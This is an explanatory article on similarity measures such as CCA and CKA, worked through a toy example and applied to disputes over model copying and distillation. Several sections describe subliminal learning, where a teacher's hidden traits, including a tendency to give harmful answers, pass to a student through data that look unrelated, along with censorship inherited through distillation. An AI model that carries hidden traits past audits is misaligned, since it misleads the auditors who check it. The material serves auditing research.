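# Representational similarity measures and the detection of inherited behaviour in distilled models

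## Distilled models and the question of inheritance

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare the internal activations of two neural networks given the same inputs. The best known are canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers mostly use them to study whether separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. Some also use them, more contentiously, to decide whether one model has inherited something from another.

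In the typical case, an auditor wants to know what, if anything, a suspect model took from an older model that somebody believes to be its source. The auditor has the weights of both models, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. The auditor can also run both models on any input and record every intermediate value.

A dispute of this kind began in South Korea on 1 January 2026. Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's language model Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had built Solar for a government programme that required training from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was that some LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that rescale the values inside each layer, were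 96.8% similar in the two models. Upstage disclosed its training records in a live broadcast on 2 January, and Ko apologised on 3 January.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains where the number came from. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive in many language models, so the lists from two models point in roughly the same direction whatever the models' history. Once the analysts subtracted each list's mean, the correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, no higher than the 0.02 between GLM and Phi, an independently developed Microsoft model. INTELLECT-3, which is a fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, scored about 1.0 against its source. Ko had compared weights rather than activations, but a similarity score of either kind means little until someone has computed it for pairs of models whose history is known.

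### Activations and probe inputs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Each number in that result is the activation of one neuron. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn each token into a list of activations, often several thousand long, and the last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. The model converts the logits into probabilities and samples from them to produce the text a user sees.

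Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations depend on the input, so an auditor compares them by running the same set of probe inputs through both models. For each layer of each model, this yields an activation matrix with one row per probe input and one column per neuron. For example, if the auditor keeps only the activations at each sentence's last token, 1,000 probe sentences and a layer of 4,096 neurons give a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix.

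The rows of two such tables correspond, because row 12 comes from the same sentence in both, but the columns do not, because neuron 17 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 17 in a separately trained model. The two layers may not even have the same width. CCA and CKA score the two tables despite this mismatch. The choice of probe inputs also limits what any score can detect, so a habit that appears only on questions about Taiwan may not show up in a table built from arithmetic problems.

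### Four routes of inheritance

The most direct route to inheritance is for a developer to copy a trained network's weights and alter the copy. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, pruning deletes weights or whole neurons, and merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging. The result can stay very close to the original. In INTELLECT-3, Sionic AI found that fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the LayerNorm values in the earliest layers, but the average change in the first layer was only about 0.0005.

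In distillation, a student model trains to imitate a teacher model's outputs, either text the teacher wrote or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry much more information per token than the text does. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that developers often distil their own large models to make cheaper versions for customers.

The student's base model affects how an auditor should interpret a similarity score. If teacher and student start from the same base, their weights and activations are already alike before distillation, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence that any distillation took place. If the student starts from a different base, the two share no weights, and any resemblance must come from distillation or from what competent language models have in common anyway.

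A developer can also train a student to match the teacher's activations. The training objective penalises differences between the activations of chosen layers in the two models, using a learned linear map where the layer widths differ. Successful training therefore produces high similarity scores in those layers. This method requires access to the teacher's internals, which an outside customer of a commercial model does not have.

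| Route | Weights in common? | Trains on the source's outputs? | Trains on the source's activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of weights | Yes, copied and then altered | Not necessarily | No |
| Distillation, same base | Yes, through the common base | Yes | No |
| Distillation, different base | No | Yes | No |
| Activation matching | Only if the bases match | Often, as an additional target | Yes |

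The table leaves out at least one channel. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model can pass traits to a student by scoring the student's answers during training, even if the student sees nothing the model writes.

Public accusations allege different routes of inheritance, and the evidence available to an auditor depends on the route. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI pointed to a correlation between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's laboratory denied having built on another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Liu reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of training on outputs from more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. A US official later alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable into its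 K3 model, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Anyone can download K3's weights, but Fable's are private, so an outside auditor cannot build the second activation matrix needed for a representational comparison.

### Lineage and traits

Lineage means descent through reused weights, while a trait is a behavioural tendency such as a preference, a bias or a readiness to give harmful answers. A model can descend from another without sharing a given trait, or share the trait without descending from it. The relatives of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 illustrate both cases.

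R1 refuses many questions about Chinese politics or answers them with stock official phrases. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, excluding any that one of three other companies' models flagged as unsafe. They then gave these prompts to models related to R1.

One of these was Perplexity's *R1 1776*, which is R1 with further training to remove the censorship. It censored none of the 10,030 prompts, and Perplexity found that its reasoning scores were on a par with R1's. If a lineage test correctly labelled this model a derivative of R1, an auditor would still be wrong to infer that it censors like R1.

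DeepSeek had also released six smaller models, built by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Distillation passed on enough skill for them to do well on mathematics and coding benchmarks, but almost none of R1's censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that the smaller models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts.

This is probably because the training samples contained very few censored answers, since a student easily learns to censor when they are present. The same researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary distillation examples mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting student contained none of R1's weights, but it acquired R1's behaviour on that subject and gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its benchmark scores changed little.

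### Subliminal learning

In the Taiwan experiment, anyone who read the training data would have found the censored answers. Auditing is hardest when the data look harmless. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) showed that a trait can pass from teacher to student through data with no apparent connection to it.

The main experiment prompts one copy of a base model, the teacher, to love owls. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a filter discards every answer that departs from a strict numerical format. A second copy, the student, is fine-tuned on the remaining numbers without the owl prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls much more often than it did before fine-tuning. Students fine-tuned on numbers from an unprompted teacher serve as the control.

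The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when program code or written-out mathematical reasoning replaced the numbers. A teacher that tended to give harmful answers passed on that tendency too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they asked could reliably spot the hidden trait in the data.

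"Preference" may be too specific a word for what the student acquires. In the comments on the forum version of the study by Cloud and colleagues, a reader who had reproduced the owl result prompted the student to name its *least* favourite animal. The student produced "owl" about 1% of the time, compared with less than 0.0005% for the original model, so some of the effect may be a general tendency to produce the word.

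The trait mostly did not pass between different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because both started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of an earlier training run.

A theorem in the same study offers a partial explanation. Let *t* be the small change in weights that turned the common starting model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that records how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly *Jt*. For a squared-error loss, one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by *s = αJᵀJt*, where *α* is a positive step size. The overlap between the two changes is

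*s · t = α‖Jt‖²*

which cannot be negative. Since *t* was itself a small step that lowered the teacher's training loss, a student that moves along *t* lowers that loss as well. The subject of the training inputs plays no part in the argument. If *t* made the model more likely to name owls, imitating the teacher's numbers pushes the student the same way, unless the change left the teacher's outputs on those inputs untouched.

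The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Teacher and student must start from identical weights, and each must take a single small gradient step. The student must match the teacher's logits, not text sampled from them, and the outputs must be unfiltered. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the student's loss on the teacher's training objective will not rise. The language-model experiments break several of these conditions, and a co-author of the study agreed in the forum discussion that the theorem alone would not have predicted their results.

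The biggest gap concerns long training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the common starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence that alignment does last over many steps, but only in a small classifier of handwritten digits.

Newer experiments have weakened the claim that a common base is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number-sequence trials on small open models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the target animal than any control student, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different initial weights and a different order of training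 data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The trait also passed between two model families with different architectures. Some of the strongest cross-model results came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the effect in practice.

A shared base model does not guarantee that a student will inherit its teacher's trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding but found essentially no effect in Ministral, one of the three model families it tested. Training settings also matter. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its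 weights could change, and 87% of the time when it was restricted to the simplest kind of low-rank update, which can alter each weight matrix in only one direction. An auditor who knew the base model, the teacher and the training data exactly would therefore still not know whether the student had the trait.

The earlier experiments concerned simple tendencies that a short prompt can also produce, which left open whether subliminal learning only strengthens what a model can already do. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a small neural network that no language model could have encountered before, whose random weights turn four numbers into four others. The teacher, a Qwen model, needed 50,000 examples to learn the mapping. It then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed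 any that contained digits or words from the task. They trained a student from the same base model to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, excluding any that the filter would have caught.

The student partly learned the function. Its predictions explained 38% of the variance in the true outputs (a mean R² of 0.38), against 92% for the teacher. A straight-line fit to the original examples explained 27%, so the student had learned some of the nonlinear part, but not much. When the student trained on the teacher's sampled text instead of its probabilities, its predictions explained none of the variance.

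Dubiński and colleagues got a stronger result with letter counting, which the base model did badly. They trained a student on the sampled text of a letter-counting teacher's answers, which were unrelated to letter counting, and the student's accuracy on the task rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Answers from a Qwen teacher did not improve a student built on a different base model, Nemotron, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

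Researchers disagree about where an auditor should look for this kind of inheritance. Some argue that a student's activations come to resemble its teacher's, so a high similarity score is evidence that the student has inherited something. Others argue that a trait occupies only a few of the thousands of directions in a layer, so a score computed from the whole layer will miss it. A third group examines the models' outputs, or how a model differs from a reference model such as its base, instead of directly comparing the two models' activations.

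## How the similarity measures work

The common similarity measures can give very different scores to the same pair of layers. In the example below, one gives 0.9999 and another gives 0.5. The measures differ in which changes they ignore and in how much weight they give to small features, so whether a high score is evidence of inheritance depends on what that score measures.

### Why neurons do not line up

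The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If a developer swapped neurons 17 and 403 in one layer of a trained network, along with the weights connecting them to the next layer, every output would stay the same, but the layer's activation matrices before and after the swap would differ in two columns. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different arrangements of neurons.

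A network can also spread one feature over many neurons, so that no single neuron in the other model matches it. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained two image classifiers from different random starts and looked for combinations of neurons that the two shared. When they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to its best 25 combinations, the network kept nearly all its accuracy. Keeping the top 20 combinations worked better than keeping 100 individual neurons chosen for their close relation to those combinations. Each useful combination therefore seems to draw on five or more neurons on average.

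A direction in activation space assigns one weight to each neuron in a layer. The weighted sum of the layer's activations gives one number for each probe input. The measures below compare directions, or the distances between the activations for different inputs, instead of individual neurons.

Copied models are a partial exception. After light fine-tuning, neuron 17 probably still has much the same function as neuron 17 in the original, so comparing the models neuron by neuron can work. But anyone who wants to hide the copying can shuffle the neurons without reducing performance. A measure that ignores the order of the neurons gives the same score before and after the shuffle.

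### Invariance

A measure is invariant to a change if the change never alters the score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list the invariances of each measure they survey, and four kinds of change matter most here:

- Permutation reorders the neurons.
- Rotation turns the whole cloud of inputs in activation space and leaves every distance and angle between inputs as it was. The term here includes reflections, and permutation is a special case.
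- Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, by any amounts, as long as it flattens none of them completely.

Adding a constant to a neuron's activations is another change, but most analysts first remove any such constant by subtracting each column's mean. This is called centring, and everything below assumes it.

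Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps of a layer's activations. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that does, because the next layer's weights can always be adjusted to cancel such a map. If *X* holds a layer's activations and *W* the next layer's weights, the next layer computes *XW*. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *X* with *XA* and *W* with *A⁻¹W* leaves this product unchanged, so the two networks behave identically.

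In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that stretching a representation more in some directions than in others affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also showed that networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. If the variance along a direction is consistent between networks, a measure that ignores it discards information. They therefore recommended measures that are invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, but not to every invertible linear map.

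A similarity measure cannot distinguish two activation matrices if it is invariant to a transformation that turns one into the other. For example, fine-tuning might make an existing feature ten times stronger and change nothing else. That change is an invertible linear map, so a measure that is invariant to all such maps, as Raghu and colleagues wanted, would give the activations before and after fine-tuning a perfect similarity score.

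### A two-feature example

Consider a teacher and a student with two neurons each, and four probe prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Teacher, neuron 1 | Teacher, neuron 2 | Student, neuron 1 | Student, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question about owls | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| English statement about trains | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Korean statement about owls | −5 | 0.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
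| Korean question about trains | −5 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |

Neuron 1 encodes exactly the same large feature in both models, separating English from Korean. Neuron 2 encodes a small feature in the teacher, separating owls from trains, and an unrelated feature in the student, separating questions from statements.

Let *u*, *v* and *w* be the language, owl and question patterns. Each is a centred column of four numbers whose squares sum to 1, and the three columns are uncorrelated. The teacher's activation matrix is *X = [10u, v]* and the student's is *Y = [10u, w]*. In each model, the language feature is ten times as large as the other feature, so it has 100 times the variance.

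### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis dates from the 1930s, and Raghu and colleagues were the first to use it to compare deep networks. It looks for a combination of the teacher's neurons and a combination of the student's neurons that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the probe inputs. In symbols, it chooses lists of weights *a* and *b* to maximise

*ρ₁ = corr(Xa, Yb)*

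It then finds the pair of combinations with the next highest correlation, *ρ₂*, among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and carries on until the narrower layer runs out of directions. If there are *k* pairs, the usual summary is their average:

*mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k*

In practice, programs compute all the correlations at once. They first whiten *X* and *Y*, which means replacing each matrix's columns with uncorrelated columns of length 1 that span the same patterns. The correlations are the singular values of *PᵀQ*, where *P* and *Q* are the whitened matrices.

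Whitening turns the teacher's *[10u, v]* into *[u, v]* and the student's *[10u, w]* into *[u, w]*. The language pattern, *u*, matches perfectly, so *ρ₁* = 1. The remaining patterns, *v* and *w*, are uncorrelated, so *ρ₂* = 0. Mean CCA is therefore 0.5. Because whitening removes the factor of 10, the small feature counts as much as the large one.

Equal weighting is a problem if most of a layer's directions are noise. Suppose the teacher and student shared both features exactly, but each layer also had 98 directions of faint noise unrelated to the noise in the other. With enough inputs, two of the correlations would be 1 and the other 98 would be close to 0. The mean CCA would be about 0.02, even though the models differ only in noise.

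Real layers seem to contain many such directions. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared a layer at various points in training with the same layer at the end. Many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled kept drifting. The researchers concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise.

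SVCCA, or singular vector CCA, tries to remove the noise first. It has three steps:

1. Use a singular value decomposition to list each layer's directions in order of variance.
2. Keep the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, and drop the rest.
3. Run CCA on what is left and average the correlations.

Raghu and colleagues motivated the truncation step with a hypothetical example. One layer has 50 directions. A second has the same 50 plus 150 of noise, and a third has the same 50 plus 150 that are useful. Plain CCA gives the same list of correlations when comparing the first layer with either of the others. Truncation makes the two comparisons give different results, provided that the noise has low variance and the useful directions do not.

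This condition fails in the owl example. The language feature accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA drops *v* from the teacher and *w* from the student. It then compares *u* with *u* and gives a score of 1.

This result is fragile. If the language feature were 9.9 times as large as the small one instead of 10 times, it would explain 98.99% of the variance, so the program would keep both directions and the score would fall to 0.5. The appendix of the original paper also states the cut-off differently, as 99% of the summed singular values, which measure a direction's size, not its variance. By that rule the language feature accounts for only 10/11, or 91%, and the score is again 0.5. Other researchers keep a fixed number of directions, such as the top ten in Kang, Canatar and Chung's *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025). An SVCCA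 score is therefore hard to interpret unless its author gives the truncation rule.

PWCCA, or projection-weighted CCA, keeps every direction but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Morcos and colleagues weight each correlation by how much of the original layer its direction accounts for:

*PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + … + αₖρₖ) / (α₁ + … + αₖ)*, where *αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|*

Here *xⱼ* is the column of activations for the teacher's neuron *j*, and *hᵢ* is the pattern that the teacher's *i*-th combination produces across the inputs, scaled to length 1. In the example, *h₁ = u*. Its overlap is 10 with the column *10u* and 0 with the column *v*, so *α₁* = 10. The same calculation with *h₂ = v* gives *α₂* = 1. PWCCA is therefore (10 × 1 + 1 × 0)/11 = 10/11, or about 0.91.

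In an artificial test with known amounts of shared signal and unshared noise, Morcos and colleagues found that the plain average fell quickly as they added noise. PWCCA fell most slowly, and SVCCA was in between.

The weights come from one layer, so the score can depend on which model supplies them. Suppose the student's question feature were as large as its language feature, making its matrix *[10u, 10w]*. PWCCA would still be 10/11 with the teacher's weights, but it would be 0.5 with the student's. Some analysts average the two scores.

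### Too many neurons, too few inputs

Plain CCA tells an auditor nothing when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs. The four-prompt example is small enough to show why. Since each centred column must sum to zero, four prompts allow only three independent patterns, and *u*, *v* and *w* already make up a full set. Now give each model a third neuron with a faint trace of the pattern it lacked:

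*X = [10u, v, 0.01w]* and *Y = [10u, w, 0.01v]*

Whitening scales the weakest directions of variation up to the same variance as the strongest, so each layer can now reproduce every possible pattern over the four prompts. All three canonical correlations are therefore 1, and they would almost certainly still be 1 if random numbers replaced the student's activations.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure invariant to invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between two layers if each has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and its activations for those inputs are linearly independent. Suppose *X* and *Y* are the activation matrices of two such layers, with a row for each of *n* inputs and a column for each of *p* neurons. Each matrix can be made square and invertible by adding *p − n* rows, which gives *X′* and *Y′*. The matrix *A = X′⁻¹Y′* is then an invertible linear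 map, and *XA = Y*. Because the measure is invariant to such maps, it must give *X* and *Y* the same score against any third layer.

With 1,000 probe sentences and a layer of 4,096 neurons, practically any two models would match perfectly on every canonical correlation. Chance alone still produces high correlations when there are slightly more inputs than neurons. For two layers of independent random noise, the average squared correlation is roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. With 4,096 neurons, it would be about 0.5 for 8,192 inputs and about 0.04 for 100,000.

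CCA whitens the activations, which makes it uninformative when there are fewer inputs than neurons. SVCCA reduces this problem by dropping some directions before running CCA. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance do not whiten the activations, so they stay informative, although ordinary CKA comes out too high with so few inputs and needs a debiased estimator.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without matching their neurons. For each model, it builds a table of how similar the model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two tables agree. The function that scores each pair is called a kernel. In linear CKA, the kernel is the dot product, which multiplies the two inputs' activations entry by entry and adds up the results.

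In the example, the teacher's dot product for the two owl prompts is 5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −24.75, and the student's is −25.25. The other entries in the two tables are also close to 25 or −25. No entry differs between the models by more than 0.5, so the tables are almost identical even though the models differ completely on owls.

Kornblith and colleagues showed that a program can get the same comparison directly from the activation matrices:

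*CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)*

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared overlaps between each teacher neuron and each student neuron, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the example, the only non-zero entry of *YᵀX* is 10 × 10 = 100, from the two language neurons, so the numerator is 10,000. *XᵀX* and *YᵀY* each have the entries 100 and 1 on the diagonal, so each norm is √10,001. Linear CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

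CKA and CCA are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Let *p₁, p₂, …* be the teacher's uncorrelated patterns in order of variance, each of length 1, with variances proportional to *λ₁, λ₂, …*, and let *q₁, q₂, …* and *μ₁, μ₂, …* be the same for the student. Then

*mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (pᵢ · qⱼ)² / k*

*CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (pᵢ · qⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)*

CCA and CKA both add up the overlaps between the teacher's patterns and the student's. CCA counts each overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two patterns. In the example, CKA gives the language overlap a weight of 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the overlap between the small features a weight of 1 × 1 = 1. A perfect match between the small features would have raised the CKA score by only one part in 10,001.

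To show that variance weighting was useful, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Linear CKA found the right layer in 99.3% of cases, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. No SVCCA threshold they tried revealed the order of the layers.

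CKA's advantage over CCA mostly disappeared in Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The same researchers trained ten translation models and compared 12 sublayers of each on 75,804 tokens, far more inputs than neurons. Linear CKA identified the right sublayer 74% to 96% of the time, and PWCCA 87% to 96%, depending on where in the sublayer they took the activations. PWCCA did better at three of the four positions. The evidence that CKA beats CCA therefore comes mainly from image networks and is weaker for the models involved in most inheritance disputes.

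A measure also does better on the test if it gives high scores to networks that share no weights. This is useful for studying whether independent networks learn similar things, but an auditor looking for a copied model needs unrelated networks to score low.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates one cloud of activations until it lies as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance that remains:

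*d(X, Y) = min ‖XR − Y‖*, taken over all rotations *R*

No trial and error is necessary, because the squared distance has an exact formula:

*d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗*

Here ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The formula also works when the layers have different widths, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out, although no rotation can then turn one directly into the other.

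Unlike the other measures here, plain Procrustes distance grows if all the activations grow. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested several measures against model behaviour. They followed the standard practice of centring each matrix and dividing it by its overall size ‖*X*‖. The squared distance then runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap.

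In the example, both matrices have a squared size of 101, and the nuclear norm of *XᵀY* is 100. Before normalisation, the squared distance is 101 + 101 − 200 = 2, the same as the squared distance between *v* and *w*. Normalisation divides this by 101, giving about 0.02. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes a variant that measures the angle left after rotation, which does not depend on overall size. Here that angle is about 8 degrees.

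### Representational similarity analysis

In 2008, the neuroscience paper *Representational similarity analysis* proposed a way to compare a computational model with a brain recording without pairing the model's units with the recording's channels. The method, known as RSA, tabulates the distance between a system's responses to each pair of stimuli. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), the table shows which distinctions between stimuli are prominent in a brain region or model and which are faint. To compare two systems, an analyst correlates the *n(n − 1)/2* distances in one table with the corresponding distances in the other, where *n* is the number of stimuli.

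RSA is a family of measures, since the analyst chooses both the distance and the correlation. In the example, the straight-line distance between two prompts in the same language is 1 in both models. Between prompts in different languages, the teacher's distance is 10 if the prompts agree about owls and 10.05 if they don't. The student's is 10 if both are questions or both are statements, and 10.05 otherwise. The Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of six distances is 0.99995. The Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank, is 0.5, because the step from 10 to 10.05 then counts as much as the step from 1 to 10. The RSA figures depend on these four prompts, whereas the other scores in this section hold for any *u*, *v* and *w* that are centred, uncorrelated and of length 1.

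*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. If RSA uses squared distances, the distance between inputs *i* and *j* is |*xᵢ*|² + |*xⱼ*|² − 2*xᵢ · xⱼ*. Subtracting the row and column means from the table of distances removes the first two terms and leaves the centred dot products that CKA uses, multiplied by −2. RSA in this form gives 0.9999 for the example.

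The table lists the invariances of all six measures, assuming centred activations.

| Measure | Permutation | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | Only after normalisation | No |
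| RSA with straight-line distances | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Reordering the neurons does not change PWCCA, because its weights are sums over all the neurons, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as sensitive to permutation. Rotation can change PWCCA, because it may change a sum of absolute values. RSA is also not invariant to rotation if the analyst builds the tables from correlations between activation rows, as the method's inventors did.

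### How much a small feature counts

In the example, the large feature was ten times the size of the small one. The penalty for losing the small feature depends in a simple way on this ratio, *r*.

| Measure | Score in the example | Perfect score | Shortfall when the size ratio is *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| PWCCA | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 1 | 1/(*r* + 1) |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalised | 2/101 ≈ 0.02 | 0 | 2/(*r*² + 1) |
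| Linear CKA | 10,000/10,001 ≈ 0.9999 | 1 | 1/(*r*⁴ + 1) |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 1 | 0 if *r* is at least 9.95, otherwise 1/2 |

Mean CCA does not depend on feature size. For the other measures, the penalty for losing the small feature depends on *r*, its size relative to the large one. The penalty is roughly proportional to *r* for PWCCA, *r*² for Procrustes distance and *r*⁴ for CKA. CKA scales with the fourth power because it multiplies the teacher's variance by the student's, and variance is the square of size. If the small feature were a hundredth the size of the large one, losing it completely would lower CKA by one part in 100 million.

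CKA has the advantage when a feature changes in strength. Suppose the student kept the owl feature but made it ten times stronger, so its matrix became *[10u, 10v]*. Mean CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA would all be exactly 1, because the student's directions would be the same as the teacher's. Linear CKA would drop to about 0.71. An auditor would therefore miss a trait that fine-tuning had amplified if they relied on CCA alone, and could miss the replacement of a small trait if they relied on CKA alone.

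Variance is a reasonable guide to importance if low-variance directions are mostly noise, as experiments by Raghu and colleagues suggest for their networks. But those experiments measured importance by overall task performance, and a direction that hardly affects average accuracy might still control how a model answers one kind of question.

### Practical choices

Before computing a score, an auditor has to choose the layers, tokens and probe inputs, and decide how to scale the activations. Each of these choices can change the score as much as the choice of measure does.

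The last hidden layer is a common default for comparing models, and *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, uses it for most of its tests. An auditor can also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and arrange the scores in a grid, which helps when the models differ in depth. It also matters where within a layer the activations are taken. Many networks add each block's result to a running total that passes from block to block. In one image network of this type, Kornblith and colleagues found that activations taken from the running total resembled each other across blocks, but activations from inside the blocks did not. If an auditor took one model's activations from the running total and the other's from inside a block, that mismatch alone could produce a low score.

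**Tokens.** The auditor must decide which tokens' activations to use as rows. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token is a natural choice because only its activations can reflect the whole prompt. The main alternative is to average over all the tokens, and the *ReSi* benchmark tests both. Using each token as a separate row gives many more rows, such as the 75,804 from 3,000 sentences in the translation experiment. But the rows correspond only if both models split the text in the same way, and models from different developers often do not.

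The mix of probe inputs determines each feature's variance, and so its weight in CKA. If every prompt mentioned owls, the teacher's owl neuron would give the same value each time and centring would reduce its column to zero. If one prompt in 100 mentioned owls instead of one in two, the feature's variance would fall about 25-fold. Its weight in CKA would fall more than 600-fold if the feature were equally rare in both models. An auditor who suspects a particular trait can therefore raise its weight by including many prompts that bring it out and many that do not.

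**Scaling.** Centring and dividing by overall size are standard steps, and neither changes linear CKA because its formula already accounts for both. Dividing each neuron by its own standard deviation can change it. In the example, this turns the matrices into *[u, v]* and *[u, w]* and lowers linear CKA from 0.9999 to 0.5, the same value as mean CCA.

Language models contain a similar rescaling step. In the translation models, each sublayer normalised its inputs and then multiplied every neuron by a learned factor. Linear CKA identified the right sublayer 78.6% of the time from activations taken just before the multiplication and 95.6% from those taken just after it. Mean CCA scored 85.3% at both points because it is invariant to the multiplication. Two CKA scores are therefore comparable only if their activations were taken from the same side of that step.

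## The view that similar activations reveal inheritance

A derived model starts with its base model's internal representations, and fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. If derived models and their bases score far higher on a similarity measure than separately trained models do, an auditor can use the score as evidence of lineage.

Some researchers extend this reasoning from lineage to traits, and expect a similarity score to show whether a student has acquired its teacher's behaviour. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for lineage. It comes mainly from a small network that classifies handwritten digits, while the evidence for lineage comes from large language models.

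### REEF and lineage

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to help owners of open-weight models catch developers who fine-tune somebody else's model and present it as their own. Owners can watermark a model only before releasing it, so the researchers looked for a fingerprint that a model already has.

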